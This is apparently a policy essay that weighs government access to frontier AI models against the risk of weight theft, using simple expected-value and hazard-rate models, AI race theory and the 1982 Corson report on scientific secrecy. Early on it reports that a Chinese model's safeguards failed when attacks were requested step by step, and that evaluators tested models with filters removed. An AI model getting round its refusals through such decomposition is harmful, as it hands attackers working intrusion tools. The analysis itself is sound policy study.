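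As Michael says, a thief can remove the limits, but the two still in dispute at the end, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, didn't cover hacking. If China used a stolen Claude to break into American networks, American forces could use Claude to do the same to Chinese networks. The complaint would have been stronger a few months earlier, before Anthropic gave up its other restrictions.

The safeguards in commercial models don't necessarily apply to the government either. CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off but their trained refusals still in place.

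Autonomous weapons are the harder case because a large model running at a headquarters could use data from many sensors to pick targets and send orders to weapons without waiting for an officer. A rival could do this with a stolen copy of Claude, while the Pentagon would need another company's model. A rival wouldn't need Claude for small drones, which run much smaller models.

China also already has models without such limits. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it build attacks step by step, and K3's safeguards didn't stop this either. So the limits would stay unequal even if nobody stole from Anthropic again. Stolen weights would still add capability, which is a reason to guard them.

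Lambert's version of the complaint about civilians is more convincing. He warns that if the US government restricted open-weight models, Americans would be left with models whose guardrails limit cybersecurity work, while attackers elsewhere used Chinese models to probe American defences. A hospital or a bank can't ask for the versions that CAISI tested. Anthropic could help by approving more defenders to use its restricted models, regardless of what it agrees with the Pentagon. However, the White House objected when Anthropic tried this in April.

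## Weighing access against the risk of theft

Two people can agree that China will probably steal an AI model and that the theft would do great harm, but disagree about whether the developer should give its own government access. Simple algebra helps find the assumption they disagree on.

### A model with six numbers

Let q₀ be the chance that a rival steals the technology if the developer withholds it from the home government, and q₁ the chance if the developer shares it. A theft does the home country harm L. The government's use of the technology is worth b if no theft occurs and c if one does. The home government may also misuse the technology, causing harm m.

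If the developer withholds the technology, the country's expected result is −q₀L. If the developer shares it, the result is (1 − q₁)b + q₁c − q₁L − m. Sharing is therefore better when

(1 − q₁)b + q₁c − (q₁ − q₀)L > m

The first two terms are the expected value of the government's use, and the third is whatever sharing adds to the expected loss from theft.

Suppose that b = 10, c = 30 and L = 100. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. c is larger than b to reflect Emil Michael's premise that an army needs a tool more when its enemy has it too.

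| Case | q₀ | q₁ | Value of government use | Expected loss from theft | Total to compare with m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | 0.8 | 0.8 | 26 | Unchanged | 26 |
| Sharing raises the risk | 0.1 | 0.3 | 16 | 20 higher | −4 |
| State protection lowers the risk | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16 | 20 lower | 36 |

The equal-risk case is a version of the argument that a rival will steal the technology anyway. It assumes that the risk of theft is the same whether or not the government has access. In this case, sharing the technology with the government is better unless the government's misuse would do more than 26 units of harm.

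The second case fits the view that every additional user is another way for the model to leak. Sharing is the worse choice here even if the government never misuses its access. With m at zero, the break-even point is q₁ = 0.25, so this developer could accept an extra 15 percentage points of risk but not 20. A developer whose model already had a 50 per cent chance of theft could accept an extra 25 points. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) starts from the same premise about leaks and adds that if a government institute mishandles a company's secrets, companies may tell it less in future unless the law compels them.

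In the third case, which reflects the view that protection matters most, 20 of the 36 units come from the state's protection and only 16 from the government's use of the model. If the state gave the same protection without demanding access, q₀ would also fall to 0.3, and sharing would be worth 16 units. Better protection can easily be worth more than access. Cutting the chance of theft from 0.5 to 0.05 would save 45 units, while the government's use would then be worth 11.

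The values of b and c should measure what the government gains over its next-best option. One company's model may add little, since OpenAI, xAI and others are willing to supply the Pentagon. If b and c are a tenth as large, the three totals become 2.6, −18.4 and 21.6. The case for sharing at equal risk becomes very weak, but the case based on state protection still holds because most of it doesn't depend on the government's use of the model.

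No theft of a leading model's weights has been publicly confirmed, so any estimate of q₀ or q₁ relies on judgement. The two sides also value m differently, because a developer that fears mass surveillance will set it higher than an official who thinks the law already prevents abuse.

### What certain theft leaves in the comparison

If theft is certain either way, both probabilities equal 1 and the condition shrinks to

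c > m

The loss L has dropped out because the country suffers it whatever the developer does, but the harm m still counts. If c is 30, a developer that expects 40 units of harm from its government's misuse should still withhold the technology, even knowing that a rival will have it.

L drops out whenever the two probabilities are equal, including when both are 10 per cent. Certainty does raise the value of the government's use, from 12 units at 10 per cent to 30 at 100 per cent. This is the legitimate part of Michael's argument. It gives the military a stronger reason to want the model, but it doesn't address Anthropic's objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are about m.

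### Theft as a matter of time

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes it as implausible that AI companies could keep their secrets from a superpower, and recommends defending against terrorist groups and ideological insiders instead. Even if q₀ and q₁ are therefore both 1 for China, secrecy may still be useful, because these probabilities don't account for when the theft happens.

If thieves succeed at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of a theft within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the home side's expected lead is 1/λ years.

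| Arrangement | Yearly rate | Expected lead | Chance of theft within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.5 | 2 years | 39% | 99.3% |
| Shared, with extra exposure | 0.6 | 1.7 years | 45% | 99.8% |
| Shared, with state protection | 0.3 | 3.3 years | 26% | 95% |

Theft within ten years is close to certain under all three arrangements, but the lead lasts much longer under some than others. Compared with withholding access, the extra exposure shortens the lead by about four months and state protection lengthens it by about 16.

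Those months matter because the side with access can use them to make lasting gains, such as fixing software flaws that a thief who gets the model later could otherwise exploit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos. Companies with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to Chinese and Russian companies that couldn't join. Outside researchers then reported about half as many flaws in those companies' code and moved to code that the model hadn't reached.

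But the same evidence is also a reason to let defenders use the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a period in which selected defenders have a model before everyone else. They gain a head start only if they finish putting their defences in place before a rival gets the model and before any public release. If they need 1/μ years on average and nobody plans a public release, the chance that they finish first is μ/(μ + λ). An agency that needs six months on average has a μ of 2, so it would beat a thief with a rate λ of 0.6 about 77 per cent of the time. Withholding the model from that agency would lengthen the lead by four months, but the agency couldn't use the model to fix anything during that time.

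Commey leaves out leaks by the selected defenders, which cause the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 here. But the paper, unlike the table, takes into account that a rival can steal a model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or develop its own, and needs only the quickest of these to work. If the routes are independent, their rates can be added together.

A rival's own progress makes a large difference for AI. Chinese companies took about seven months on average to match American models, according to Epoch AI's measurements, a rate of about 1.7 a year. Adding theft at 0.5 a year brings the total to 2.2 and the expected lead to 5.4 months. Sharing with extra exposure then shortens the lead by about a week, and state protection lengthens it by about 16 days. This calculation treats China's progress as random, which isn't really accurate, but assuming a fixed seven-month gap makes the differences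 even smaller. Preventing theft extends the lead much more when the rival is slow to develop an ability itself, as Chinese companies seemed to be with hacking in mid-2026.

Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives a rival an advantage in access only if the rival can find an adequate substitute faster than the domestic users who are shut out. If the models that OpenAI agreed to supply were good enough for the work, losing Claude can hardly have put the Pentagon behind China. A small hospital without the Pentagon's buying power might wait much longer for a substitute.

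Commey compared four ways of releasing a model, from tightly controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, and found that each was best under some assumptions. The results also depended strongly on the ranges Commey allowed for the inputs. The six-number model has the same weakness, so it is better for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

### When to use a secret that may not last

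The closest older parallel to q₀ and q₁ is in *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014), which considers a government that knows a secret way into an enemy's computers and must decide when to use it. The secret's persistence, P, is the chance that it survives another year unused, and its stealth, S, is the chance that it survives being used. P is roughly 1 − q₀, and S is roughly 1 − q₁.

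The government knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake next year. It therefore picks a threshold, T, and uses the secret only when the stakes reach it. If p is the chance of that happening in a given year, G is the average gain when it does and w is the discount on next year's gains, the secret is worth

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrated this with an example in which the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, and using the secret halves its chance of survival. If the secret has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting the year unused, the best policy is to use it at once, even on a roll of 1. If it is sure to last unused, the government should wait for a 4 or higher. It should be even more patient if a few rare events matter far more than the rest.

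Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber conflict supports using a secret capability early if the secret won't last even when nobody uses it. But the model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that a government loses the use of its secret when the enemy finds out. A government whose AI model is stolen can keep using it, but the thief can use it too, and the model of cyber conflict has no term for that loss. Adding one would make a government more patient, especially about putting weights where an enemy could capture them. For example, an army might test its AI models on servers in peacetime and load them onto weapons only in a crisis.

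### Races, spies and safety

Most formal work on AI races is about accidents rather than theft, but some of it is relevant to the size of L. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

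When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If a theft halves its lead, the risk rises to 70 per cent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that people worried about AI accidents should oppose spying even if they don't care which side wins, because spies shorten the lead and increase enmity. On this view, L should include the added risk of disaster for everyone, including the thief.

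Another finding seems to favour secrecy. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' model gives no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies this finding. States compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability, but may cut corners to win if they learn they are close, so information can raise or lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model exaggerates the second effect because it assumes that even the tiniest advantage wins the race.

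Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies' newest abilities stay hidden until release. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build by cheating on an agreement before its rival responds, and the more tempting cheating becomes.

These results suggest that the effect of spying depends on what the spy takes. A spy who reports how strong the leader is may even help the leader. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) describes Barrachina and colleagues' model of industrial espionage, in which an established company benefits when a possible competitor spies on it, if both know how accurate the spying is. A plausible reason is that the competitor sees the company's strength and stays out of the market. Stealing weights does not help the leader in this way, because it gives the rival some of that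 strength.

### The Corson report

American officials had a similar argument about Soviet spying in the early 1980s. Dale Corson recalled in *What price security?* that the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego in August 1982, a few days before it began. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, was then leading a panel on scientific secrecy whose 19 members included a former director of the NSA. The panel published its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), that September.

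The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But it found that open scientific communication had contributed little to these losses. It thought that leaks were inevitable in the long run and that other countries would eventually make the same discoveries. It added that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, since a government that knows something is possible can confidently start its own programme.

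Even so, the National Academy of Sciences panel said that where the government had to keep something secret, it should classify it "strictly" and guard it "carefully". The panel wanted most other research to be open. In a small "gray area" between the two, it said, the government could set lighter limits, such as keeping citizens of certain countries off a project or asking for 60 days to suggest changes to a paper. The panel also wanted to drastically cut the government's list of militarily critical technologies, which ran to about 700 pages. People later summed up the advice as building tall fences around narrow areas.

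The panel would allow restrictions on university research only if the technology met four conditions. It had to be developing rapidly and moving quickly from science to use. It had to have direct military uses, or have both civilian and military uses and involve production techniques worth protecting. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term. Finally, the United States had to be its only source, or any other sources had to be friendly countries that guarded it equally well.

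The panel wrote these conditions for universities, but they work quite well for AI models. The weights of the newest American models probably meet all four. A model fails the last two if Chinese companies have already released an equally good one that anybody can download. A developer following this advice would concentrate its security on its newest weights and unpublished training methods, where L in the six-number model is large, and relax it as rivals caught up.

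Where it did not recommend restrictions, the panel relied on "security by accomplishment", its term for inventing new things faster than the Soviet Union could absorb the old ones. That was a reasonable strategy against an economy that was slow to turn research into products. It is riskier against Chinese AI companies that trail by several months, and it gives little protection against the theft of model weights, which a thief can use without mastering the research behind them.

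The panel also studied a voluntary arrangement under which cryptographers sent their papers to the NSA before publication. According to Corson, cryptographers had submitted about 50 papers, and the agency had proposed changes to only a couple. The panel doubted that this would work in other fields, because cryptography was so small that its researchers all knew each other. Frontier AI is also a small field, in that only a few companies have the strongest models. That may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI could consult the NSA about their cryptography findings in 2026 without a law requiring it.

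President Reagan cited the report in a directive on keeping fundamental research as open as possible, although the directive reflected the panel's advice imperfectly, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Neither the panel nor the directive addressed a company that withholds technology from its own government. But the panel's advice implies that a government that gets a copy of restricted technology must guard it as strictly as the developer guards the original.

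### Rivals that react

The six-number model holds q₀ and q₁ fixed, but spies respond to what a developer does. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which defenders and attackers both invest in AI. The more the defender invests, the more the attacker gains from investing too, because there is more defence to wear down. A developer that expects better security to cut the chance of theft from 0.5 to 0.3 may therefore get a smaller reduction. Similarly, the Corson panel warned that closing off leaks from the United States would make other countries with the technology more attractive targets.

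Making theft harder could create other risks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence might provoke military action if rivals couldn't spy on it. Gathering the work in a few heavily guarded places would also make it easier to attack. At home, a forum post, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, points out that a lead is worth more when nobody can steal it, and raises the possibility that better security could therefore encourage companies to race. Neither effect is a good reason to leave weights unguarded, but either could make the benefit of security smaller than q₀L.

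Routes to a technology can also help each other, and simply adding their rates ignores this. On August 11, 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it built the atomic bomb, partly because officials thought the Soviet Union would easily learn most of the contents anyway. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist, and spies filled in what it left out, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The stolen plutonium design also weakened an American effort to buy up the world's good uranium ore, because the Soviet Union could make plutonium from its own poorer ore. Similarly, stolen AI research that reduced the need for computing power would weaken American controls on chips.

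### Bargains and partial access

In the model, the developer also has only two choices, full access or none, whereas real developers and governments negotiate over terms. In the case where state protection lowers the risk of theft, suppose the government's misuse would do 40 units of harm. Sharing is then worth 16 + 20 − 40, or −4, so the developer should refuse. If two usage limits would cut the harm to 10 and reduce the value of the government's use from 16 to 11, sharing with those limits is worth 11 + 20 − 10, or 21, and the country does better than with either full access or none.

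The two sides might still fail to agree. A government that puts m at zero thinks it loses 5 units under the limits and gains nothing. It may also expect to get its way by threatening, as the Pentagon did in February 2026, to withdraw contracts or take the model by law. The developer can threaten to walk away, but that threat is weaker when competitors are ready to supply the government instead. The formula omits this bargaining power, which may decide the outcome.

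Hosted access is another compromise, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets officials use the model on its servers. In the case where giving the government its own copy raises the chance of theft from 0.1 to 0.3, hosted access might raise it only to 0.12. Suppose it also makes the government's use a quarter less valuable, since officials can't send secret files to those servers. The use is then worth 9.3 and the extra risk subtracts 2, so the total is 7.3 instead of −4.
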